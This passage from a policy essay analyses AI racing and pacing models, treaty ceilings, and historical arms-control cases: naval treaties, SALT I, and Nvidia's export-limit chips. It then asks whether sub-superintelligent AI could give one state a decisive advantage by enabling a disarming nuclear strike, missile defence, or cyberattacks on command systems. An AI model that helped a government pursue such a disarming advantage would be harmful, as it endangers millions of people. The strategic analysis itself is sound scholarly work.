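That doesn't guarantee that they will. A company that slows from full speed to g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. If its rival slows down too, it gets (1 − g)β back, or 0.5, because its rival is no longer pulling ahead. Slowing together therefore costs each company 0.5, while slowing alone costs 1. An effective hazard of 0.9 is enough to justify slowing together but not slowing alone. This gives three regions:

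| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; no equilibrium keeps level companies at the threshold |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies where neither company can do better by changing only its own, given both companies' capabilities and the level of the threshold.

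In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is on the threshold at 0.20 and its rival is at 0.10. If both follow the pacing profile, the leader slows down, its rival draws level, and both then stay on the threshold permanently. If the rival is going to race regardless, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of current profit by slowing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing immediately, so it races, even though it would prefer that both paced. An agreement could help here by changing what each side expects, without making either more cautious.

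Faster progress on safety, greater danger and greater patience all favour pacing. If the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, which moves the example into the region where pacing is the only equilibrium. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing company.

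### Close to the line, but stable

In the pacing equilibrium, the companies do what the concentration claim predicts. Suppose both start one unit below the threshold, with g at 0.5. They race for two units of time, during which each gains two units of capability and the threshold rises by one. After that, both stay exactly at the threshold, and either could cross it at any moment.

The rivals don't cross the limit because doing so would put their own profits at risk. A cap can therefore calm the race and still concentrate rivals just below the limit. Two equally capable rivals can be as close to the limit as possible without either wanting to go further, but only if crossing is dangerous enough and each expects the other to stay back.

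However, if the leader is already too far above the threshold, it keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and staying exposed to disaster in the meantime. So a deal reached late might fail even if the same deal would have held earlier. A larger lead also makes the leader less willing to stop. When it does stop, it lets its rival catch up, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that democracies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

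The threshold isn't always the best place for the companies either. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard is constant and in the middle region, and the companies are patient enough, both can earn more by taking turns developing at risk than by pacing. Two governments that shared the profits of AI might likewise agree to go beyond a safe limit together.

Restraint by one country alone can make a catastrophe more likely. In Gan's model of two countries, a catastrophe occurs in 80% of full-speed races. Gan then imposes a monthly risk ceiling on the leading country only, slowing it whenever its AI becomes too dangerous. The leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%, but the chance that either country causes one rises to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which gives the follower time to develop equally dangerous AI. If the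 leader instead uses no more than 5% of its compute for research throughout and reserves 25% for safety, the chance of a catastrophe falls to 41%. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they suggest that a one-sided limit can be worse than none if it takes effect only once AI is very capable.

A rule that covers safety but not speed may also do little to slow a race. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The accord wouldn't lengthen that period, because each company would gain as much from speed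 as before. A common rule on how much compute goes into research would lengthen it to 69 months.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

So far, each company can see exactly how capable the other is. In practice, AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, L, between developing a model and deploying it. In this version, only deployed models earn profits, create danger and become visible to the rival.

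In the middle region, the threat of a race keeps both companies pacing. Each stays on the threshold as long as the other appears to, and races forever if it discovers a breach. If detection is delayed, a company can race for L units of time before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of L(1 − g), which its rival can't close because neither can go faster than full speed. A longer delay therefore means a larger lead and a stronger temptation to race.

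The longest delay at which pacing is still worthwhile depends on how dangerous it is to cross the threshold. In the same example with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, a company that secretly races gets a payoff of 0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4L), where L is the delay. With no delay this is 0.345, below the 0.4 it gets from pacing. The two payoffs are equal when L is about 0.61, which allows a secret lead of about 0.3 units of capability. With a longer delay, the company does better by racing. If the hazard is only 0.6, the longest delay falls to about 0.09. Rivals that see little danger in crossing a limit therefore need to be able to observe each other almost immediately.

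Below the lower cutoff, no amount of openness makes pacing an equilibrium. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can be an equilibrium at any delay, because racing ahead brings no gain even if the rival never stops pacing. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium at any delay, so openness can make restraint possible but doesn't ensure it.

Companies can therefore benefit from revealing their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could do this through embedded evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Treaty inspectors would have a similar role, and their usefulness would depend on how quickly they noticed a breach.

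Fudenberg and Koh's model is too optimistic about a pause in one respect. Its top speed is always 1, so a company that has held back for years can't race any faster than it could at the start. In Gan's model of a mutual pause, by contrast, growing computing power creates an overhang of unused capacity that would make progress sudden if the limit failed.

Gan also finds that agreements are hardest to keep between equals, as two countries at the same ceiling would be. In Gan's main example, the follower has much less effective computing power than the leader and needs 12 months to catch up. With equal computing power, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two were also equal in capability, a secret advance would put the cheater ahead immediately. If any lead were enough to win, no finite amount of monitoring could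 then deter cheating.

An agreement can last longer if a cheat needs a larger lead to gain a decisive advantage. In Gan's example, if the decisive lead is 12 months' progress at full speed, an agreement between equals can last about 12.4 months, compared with 18.9 months for unequal countries. If six months' progress is enough, the agreement can't work even at the start. Halving the cost of monitoring would shorten the time each side needs to respond, and could make some of these agreements possible. A ceiling can therefore become harder to maintain because it brings rivals level, and how much harder depends on the size of the decisive lead.

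### From a danger level to a treaty line

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, everyone knows the threshold at which AI becomes dangerous, and the danger itself discourages companies from crossing it. A treaty line, by contrast, is a number that negotiators choose. A cautious treaty would set it well below the dangerous level, so a country could cross it without any immediate risk of disaster. If negotiators set the line too high, both countries could obey the treaty and still be in danger.

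Penalties would then have to deter countries from crossing the line, as danger does in the model. The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how strong they would need to be. Suppose a country that crosses the line risks losing everything at a constant rate. In the example with g at 0.5, that rate must be at least 1 if its rival keeps pacing, which means a 63% chance of losing everything within one unit of time. If its rival notices at once and starts racing too, a rate of 0.5 is enough, because the country no longer gains a lead by cheating.

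A line that never moves would need stronger penalties. With g at 0, the two rates double to 2 and 1, because staying below the line means giving up all growth in capability instead of half. By this reasoning, a rising ceiling like the one in the early years of Plan A would be easier to enforce than a permanent freeze. Countries would give up less under a freeze if they could keep growing richer by making better use of the AI they already had, a possibility the model leaves out.

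Governments also have different goals from companies. The companies in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also considered the harm to everyone else, as a government might. But governments also compete for security and may value a lead for reasons other than profit, which would mean a higher β in the model. A higher β lowers the danger needed to make slowing together worthwhile, because each side gains more when its rival slows down. It doesn't change what a side loses by slowing alone. Intense rivalry would therefore widen the range of danger levels at which both racing and restraint are possible, and make the outcome depend more on what each government expects the other to do.

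## What happened when earlier rivals capped one class of weapon?

In several of the models, rivals build up to a cap and spend what they save on whatever it leaves out. Navies did much the same after 1922, and nuclear forces after 1972, under treaties that the rivals had negotiated. American limits on chip exports drew a similar response a century after the naval treaty, although the United States imposed them without China's agreement. Nvidia, an American company, designed chips to fit just under those limits.

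### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning larger battle fleets. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) limits the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions, none of the five countries could start building one for ten years. The treaty let Britain keep the 41,200-ton HMS Hood, much as MIRI's draft would let owners keep running models that are already over its training limit.

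The treaty also capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers. It limited other warships only individually, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, so each navy could build as many as it liked. According to *Peace and Disarmament*, a history of the interwar talks, France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, so Britain refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need to fight them. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, then proposed the limit on individual ships as a compromise.

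The treaty worked for the ships it limited. The signatories scrapped ships on schedule, and finance ministers cut naval budgets, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute. There were some evasions. The treaty let navies convert a few hulls into carriers instead of scrapping them, and critics joked that the race had merely slowed from "a fast gallop to a slow trot".

Navies turned to cruisers, whose numbers were not limited. Pen and Sword Books' *Warships After Washington* describes many ingenious attempts to get the most power out of ships that stayed within the rules. In 1925 the head of the US Navy asked for 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, the permitted maximum, along with better submarines and more carrier aviation. Congress authorised eight of the cruisers but at first paid for only two. These became the Pensacola class, which displaced 9,100 tons and carried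 ten 8-inch guns each.

Cruisers soon became a source of conflict too, and a 1927 conference on them in Geneva failed. Britain wanted to keep 70 cruisers, the United States wanted to extend the battleship ratio to smaller ships, and Japan wanted a better ratio than it had accepted in Washington. An American admiral threatened Japan with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth".

The three countries finally capped cruisers in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which also extended the pause in battleship building to 1936. Naval Gazing (2019), a blog on naval history, gives the limits on heavy cruisers, those with guns larger than 6 inches, as 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the tonnage limits as 180,000, 146,800 and 108,400, respectively. That is 10,000 tons a ship for the United States and about 9,800 for Britain,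 so the maximum size set in 1922 had become the standard.

The treaty also capped the total tonnage of light cruisers, with guns of up to 6 inches. The United States then built the Brooklyn class, light cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons with fifteen 6-inch guns. Designers again went to the limit of the rules, but this time within a fixed total tonnage. President Herbert Hoover said the agreed American and British fleets would each be about 364,000 tons smaller than Britain had proposed at Geneva, according to The American Presidency Project.

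*Peace and Disarmament* finds that the Washington agreements ended Anglo-American naval competition for a time and that rivalry between Japan and the United States subsided. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio. Vice Admiral Kanji Katō declared that war with America had begun on the day Japan accepted it, and his faction later drove treaty supporters out of influential positions. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. At the next London conference it demanded a "common upper limit" for the three largest navies, and when Britain and the United States refused, its delegates walked out in January 1936.

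Japan was asking for an equal limit for everyone, like the one an AI ceiling would impose. The two leading naval powers refused to give up their advantage, as Che and Gale's auction model would predict of a stronger rival facing a cap that makes it equal to a weaker one. The naval limits also depended on governments' belief in the 1920s that cutting military spending would make them richer. By the mid-1930s, they saw shipbuilding as a way out of the Depression. These larger changes contributed more to the agreement's collapse than the strain over cruisers did.

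### Missiles and warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in May 1972. The first, known as SALT I, froze missile launchers for five years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and have up to 710 launch tubes on submarines. The Soviet Union could have 1,618 silos and 950 tubes. The agreement didn't limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile.

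That omission mattered because the United States was already fitting missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each hit a different target. *SALT Treaties* attributes the omission to a delay in the talks, which were due to start in the autumn of 1968 but began a year later. In the meantime, the United States successfully tested MIRVs five years ahead of the Soviet Union and so had a lead to protect.

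Both sides kept roughly to the freeze on silos. The United States stayed at 1,054. The Soviet Union had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to FAS's *SALT 1*, but stopped and later retired some. Both put more warheads on the missiles they had, as these end-of-year estimates show:

| | US, 1972 | US, 1979 | USSR, 1972 | USSR, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,547 | 1,398 |
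| Warheads on those missiles | 1,644 | 2,144 | 1,547 | 4,186 |
| All strategic warheads, including submarines and bombers | 7,873 | 10,800 | 2,550 | 6,700 |

The Soviet totals in the last row come from *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997). By their count, the Soviet arsenal kept growing until 1989, when it reached 11,540 warheads. The Pentagon published lower figures for both countries: 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads in mid-1972, and 9,200 and 5,000 at the start of 1979. Norris and Cochran attribute the difference partly to secrecy about how many weapons American bombers carried. By either count, the Soviet arsenal at least doubled in seven years while the number of Soviet land-based missiles fell.

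This growth should not be attributed to the freeze. The American total had risen by more than 2,600 in the two years before the agreement, compared with about 2,900 in the seven years after it. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from May of that year, states that MIRVs would roughly double the warheads on the Minuteman force and that no more land-based launchers were planned. The limit therefore constrained the United States little, because it restricted a kind of growth that only the Soviet Union was pursuing. Soviet leaders chose multiple-warhead missiles after a debate in the late 1960s and early 1970s. SALT I did not restrict either country's multiple-warhead programme.

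Relations improved for a few years and then deteriorated, in large part because warheads were unrestricted. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, uses Soviet archives to compare what American officials feared with what the Soviet Union had. By the late 1970s, many in Washington believed that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90% of America's land-based missiles with only 210 of its own 1,400. The calculation depends on MIRVs. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles carry 2,100, or about two for every American silo. The same attack with single-warhead missiles would have taken more missiles than the Soviet Union had.

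But the warheads also had to land close enough to destroy a hardened silo, and satellites couldn't measure their accuracy. American intelligence estimated that half the warheads on the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 metres of the target. Soviet flight tests put the distance at 350 to 400 metres. Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the silo-destroying capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. Some projections also gave the Soviets up to 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, but they had about 6,400 in 1985.

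Podvig finds that Soviet planners mainly wanted second-strike capability, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker after a nuclear first strike. US officials believed the Soviets were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and responded with new missiles and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme. SALT II, signed in 1979, only moderately limited MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads that can each hit a different target.

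The other agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited the weapons it covered much more successfully. It allowed each country 200 interceptors, later reduced to 100, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Neither country built a nationwide missile defence in those thirty years. The treaty covered missile defence as a whole, so neither side could expand its defences and still comply by fitting more interceptors to each launcher.

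The ABM Treaty also held partly because SALT I did not limit MIRVs. An attacker could use them to add warheads and overwhelm a defence, so a large defence was a poor investment even without a treaty. The treaty's record is therefore weaker evidence that bans work than it first appears. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together when it negotiated the treaty. The treaty was presumably easier to keep because it offered something to people who wanted each of these.

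### The A800 and H800

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that met both of these thresholds. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The second was an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes a second, which is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so a slow interconnect was supposed to make Chinese clusters less useful.

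Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a processing performance of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but an interconnect speed of 400. In 2023 it released the H800, a version of its newer H100 with the interconnect speed cut from 900 to 400. The H800's processing performance was more than three times the threshold, but it was legal to export because only chips that met both thresholds needed a licence.

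Chinese engineers adapted to the slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and, according to its technical report, set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication. This reduced speed somewhat, but V3 still came close to the leading American models of the time.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the interconnect test, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences too. It also added a test of performance relative to chip size, to stop companies from getting round the rule by combining many smaller chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose processing performance of 2,368 was just under one of the new thresholds, 2,400. The new rule had a real effect on training, at which the H20 was much slower than the H800. But the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which made it well suited to running already-trained models, the use the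 rule restricted least.

Relations didn't ease. In July 2023 China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. The rule was meant to preserve an American lead, not to improve relations, and it gave China no matching assurance, so the episode is poor evidence about how two governments would behave under a mutual ceiling. It does show how quickly engineers can design to a published limit. Nvidia did so in weeks, whereas navies had taken years with cruisers.

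### How close the substitute was

The uncapped weapon was a much better substitute in some of these cases than in others. An 8-inch cruiser was useful for patrolling an empire or scouting for a fleet, but it couldn't match a battleship in combat. Navies that switched to cruisers therefore lost some of the capability they wanted, and total effort fell. The aircraft carrier proved a far better substitute, but few admirals knew that in 1922, and the treaty capped carriers too.

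A second warhead on an existing missile could replace a second missile for most purposes, and it was better for attacking silos because the attacker used fewer launchers. A freeze on launchers therefore did little to reduce the damage either country could do. The H800 was an even closer substitute. It was almost the same chip as the one it replaced, and clever programming could partly make up for the part Nvidia had slowed down.

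Whether a ban on superintelligence eases the rivalry or shifts it to AI just below the limit would depend on the same comparison. A ban would resemble the limit on battleships if governments value superintelligence mainly for things that weaker AI can't do. It would be closer to the launcher freeze if they could get most of what they want by running more copies of permitted models or combining those models with better software.

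### What the rivals could count

All these limits applied to things that were easy to measure. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that ease of measurement matters because a state won't accept a limit unless it can check that its rival is complying. But an inspector who sees enough to be sure may also learn where the rival is weak, and the rival may then be safer without a deal.

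Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. In each period, an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ. Let S be the total benefit that the deal creates, which is also the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance, and let G be what the cheat would gain by arming successfully, compared with being punished. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the deal can hold if

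(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward the cheat would expect to lose, and the right side is what it would expect to gain. Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the monitor needs to detect at least 44% of failed attempts. If the chance is 15%, it needs to detect at least 76%. Monitoring therefore needs to be much closer for weapons that a state can build quickly or that would greatly shift the balance of power.

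Coe and Vaynman then add the risk that inspections could lead to an attack. Suppose that any inspection thorough enough to detect more than 60% of attempts would also reveal enough for the monitoring state to prefer attacking to keeping the deal. The slower weapon can still be limited with a detection rate between 44% and 60%, but no level of inspection would reassure both sides about the faster one. If inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

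The interwar powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies or air forces because battleships were easier to monitor. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and reporters could keep count without inspections. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and checking them would have meant letting foreigners in. Britain refused to allow this, partly because inspectors would have discovered what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", its low stocks of war material.

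Satellites later let rivals monitor missile silos, as spies had let them monitor shipyards. Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded where a similar 1964 proposal for a nuclear freeze had failed because satellites had improved in between. Inspectors became acceptable when negotiators found ways to limit what inspectors could see. For the 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

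Iraq is their example of a deal that failed because the two needs conflicted. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Inspectors most needed to see places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

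AI resembles the aircraft factories more than the battleships. The same data centre can serve hospitals and an air force, and an inspector who could read everything on its servers could also steal the models. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of states that want to restrain costly military competition in a technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses. Negotiators would be inclined to limit what they could measure from outside, such as chips, electricity or training compute, and might leave out the algorithms that determine what those chips can do.

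A measurable limit can also fail because it restricts the wrong thing. The interconnect speed of Nvidia's A800 chip, for example, was easy to measure but was the wrong thing to limit. And when a treaty limits only what rivals can see, they may come to fear what they can't, as Americans feared the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Even if a ceiling on training compute held perfectly, officials on both sides could still worry about what the other had learned to do below it.

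### When moving the contest is an improvement

Defenders of these agreements can reply that a partial limit should be compared with no limit. The U.S. Naval Institute's history reports that historians broadly agree the naval treaties improved relations and reduced military spending, though they didn't end competition among naval officers. Coe and Vaynman also credit the treaties with restraining some arming for more than a decade. Without them, the three navies might have built the battleships they had planned and many of the cruisers too.

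SALT I can be defended in a similar way. If the Soviet Union had kept adding 200 land-based missiles a year, it would have had 1,400 more by 1979. At three warheads each, the Soviet average by then, they would have carried about 4,200 warheads. This probably overstates what the freeze prevented, since the Soviet Union might have slowed anyway once it had caught up, but some of that growth would surely have happened without the freeze.

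A first agreement can also lead to a broader one, but in these cases it took years. The naval powers capped cruisers eight years after battleships, and the superpowers first limited MIRVs seven years after freezing launchers. The Commerce Department closed the interconnect gap in one year because it didn't need anyone's consent. Eight years would be a very long time to leave a gap open in an AI agreement.

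The reply is weaker if the new contest is more dangerous than the old one. Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, describes the treaty's aim as leaving each country enough ships to defend itself while making an attempt at outright victory too risky. Cruisers were compatible with that aim, but MIRVs worked against it, because a country that fired first could destroy several missiles for each one it used, and both sides knew their own missiles were vulnerable in the same way. By this standard, an AI ceiling would be a good trade if it diverted money into factory robots, but if the money went into tools for disabling the other side's weapons, both countries could end up less safe than before, even if neither crossed the line.

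## Can AI short of superintelligence still give one side a decisive military advantage?

A ban on superintelligence removes the prospect of outright victory only if neither country can win outright with the AI that remains legal. That is easier to believe under MIRI's draft treaty, which would stop anyone from training much stronger models. A limit as high as Plan A's would allow millions of AIs as good as the best human experts, and governments might use them for work on missiles, satellites and hacking.

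### What makes a lead decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale, who researches AI policy at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, writes that Bostrom meant a lead big enough to set up a permanent world government with a single decision-maker. Pimpale's own test is easier to apply. A country has a decisive advantage if it could stop every rival from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and if its leaders might plausibly be willing to do so. Bostrom kept ability separate from willingness, but Pimpale includes both because he thinks a weapon no government would ever use hardly counts.

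An ordinary military lead falls well short of a decisive advantage. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States can't make Russia or North Korea give up anything their leaders consider vital, because both have nuclear weapons and an attacker couldn't be sure of destroying them all. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, gave these examples in a November 2025 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

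In a chapter of a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. He says a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

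AI below the line would therefore have to take away a rival's second-strike capability to be decisive. Lalwani lists three ways an attacker could do that: destroy all the rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike; cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate; or shoot down whatever the rival manages to launch.

### Finding every weapon

Missile silos are easy to find because they don't move, so nuclear powers also put missiles on submarines, and Russia and China drive some around on large trucks. AI might help an attacker find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that large constellations of radar and laser satellites could expose many submarines, which underwater drones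 could then follow.

Searching the oceans for submarines would take an enormous amount of equipment, because the search would have to cover tens of millions of square miles and seawater blocks almost all radar. Satellites can detect wakes only in certain conditions, and lasers need clear weather. Today's underwater drones can't operate for long or communicate far without giving themselves away. Defenders could jam signals or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China could also keep their submarines close to home, behind their own sensors. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, countries could move missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

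Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. The Cold War gives some reason for caution. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. The Navy never tracked them well enough to attempt a disarming strike, but the Soviet Union was slow to adapt.

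Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. Intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can go through, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. If AI narrows the search area, the attacker needs fewer warheads to cover it. But a country can cheaply counter this by hanging netting over roads, building decoys and driving its launchers faster, none of which takes advanced AI. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks AI may help deceivers more than searchers. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine".

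The attacker's biggest difficulty is having to succeed everywhere at once. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each launcher.

It would also have to trust those numbers without ever testing the whole operation. Fearon argues that nobody could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps have to work together and no realistic test is possible. Geist goes further, arguing that combining the sensor data may be computationally intractable, even for a superintelligence. Fearon's argument seems safer, because someone might discover a faster algorithm, but no algorithm can locate a launcher from data that contain no trace of it.

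Pimpale replies in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that an attacker could avoid much of the search by striking without warning in peacetime, when most countries have only a few submarines at sea and keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and their bombers at known airfields. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, but Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response.

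China may be especially exposed to such an attack. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, China keeps its nuclear weapons on low alert and stores warheads separately from missiles. But it could change both practices much faster than a rival could build a new satellite network. Keeping more submarines and launchers on patrol would make a surprise attack harder, but it would be more expensive and increase the risk of accidents.

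### What a 95% strike would leave

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think even a very good first strike would change little. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026), a summary of their interview, uses the example of a strike that is 95% effective. The table applies that 95% to estimates from the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces, 2026* (2026). Deployed strategic warheads are those on intercontinental missiles and at heavy bomber bases, while the stockpile also includes warheads in storage.

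| Country | Deployed strategic warheads | 5% of them | Military stockpile | 5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 90 | 4,400 | 220 |
| United States | 1,670 | 84 | 3,700 | 185 |
| China | 34 | 2 | 620 | 31 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 6 | 225 | 11 |

Russia's or the United States' surviving warheads could destroy dozens of cities by either count. China's position depends heavily on how many of its stored warheads it could load onto missiles before or after an attack. Either two or thirty-one warheads would be a catastrophe for the attacker, but a reckless leader might hope to stop two.

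Warheads might also survive less evenly than these averages suggest, because those on a missile submarine survive or are lost together. Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry as many as 200. An attack that would usually destroy everything could therefore still end in disaster if it missed a single submarine.

Experts disagree about whether destroying most of an enemy's arsenal is useful. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that even a strike that destroyed 90% of it would be pointless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. The US government has long held that losing two cities is much better than losing 20, a view known as damage limitation. Officials who think this way would value AI that raised the share destroyed from 80% to 95%, and their rivals would have reason to worry about it.

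Tan gives a formula for when a first strike would pay. Let I be the cost of mounting it, D the damage from retaliation and π the probability that it disarms the rival completely. If a state that waits is safe, striking pays only if disarming the rival is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I at 1 and D at 100, disarming the rival has to be worth 102 to justify an attack if the chance of success, π, is 50%, but only 26 if it is 80% and 6.3 if it is 95%. An attack therefore becomes more tempting as confidence grows, long before success is certain. But a 95% chance of disarming a rival completely is much harder to achieve than a strike that destroys 95% of its warheads. If some warheads are sure to survive, π is zero and disarming the rival can't be worth enough to justify an attack.

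Leaders may also hold back for reasons the formula leaves out. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, and some senior officers advocated a preventive war, but no president started one. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could weaken this restraint because they could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, which he estimates might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

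### Shooting down the survivors

A missile defence doesn't have to stop a full attack if a first strike has already destroyed most of the rival's missiles. Pimpale therefore thinks defence is what would make his scenario workable. He counts 44 US interceptors for intercontinental missiles and gives each a 55% chance of hitting its target. If China had 31 warheads left and used no decoys, the United States would fire two interceptors at 13 of them and one at each of the other 18, and about 11 warheads would get through. If Russia had 220 left, about 196 would get through.

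AI could help interceptors predict a missile's path and tell real warheads from decoys, and it might help engineers design lighter interceptors. The attacker still has the easier job, because decoys are cheaper than interceptors and a large salvo can overwhelm a defence. Winter-Levy says an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and it wouldn't stop Russia's.

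Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles soon after launch, before any decoys separate. But they circle the Earth, so only a few are close enough to a launch site at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to be confident of destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors. At 1,600 per missile, they could counter about 60 missiles launched together from one area, or fewer if the missiles accelerated faster than North Korea's.

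The essay cites the Trump administration's optimistic estimate of three years to build Golden Dome, its planned missile shield. A rival would see the satellites going up and could use those years to build more warheads. It could also deliver weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can reportedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and asks why a government couldn't do the same with small nuclear devices.

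### Cutting off the order to fire

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way AI might disrupt a rival's nuclear command and control, and the hardest to assess. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that people who expect AI to bring a decisive advantage count cyberwarfare that could completely disable a rival's retaliation among the possible means. Such an attack would need no new factories or satellites, so a country could prepare it faster than any of the alternatives, and its rival might not notice the preparations.

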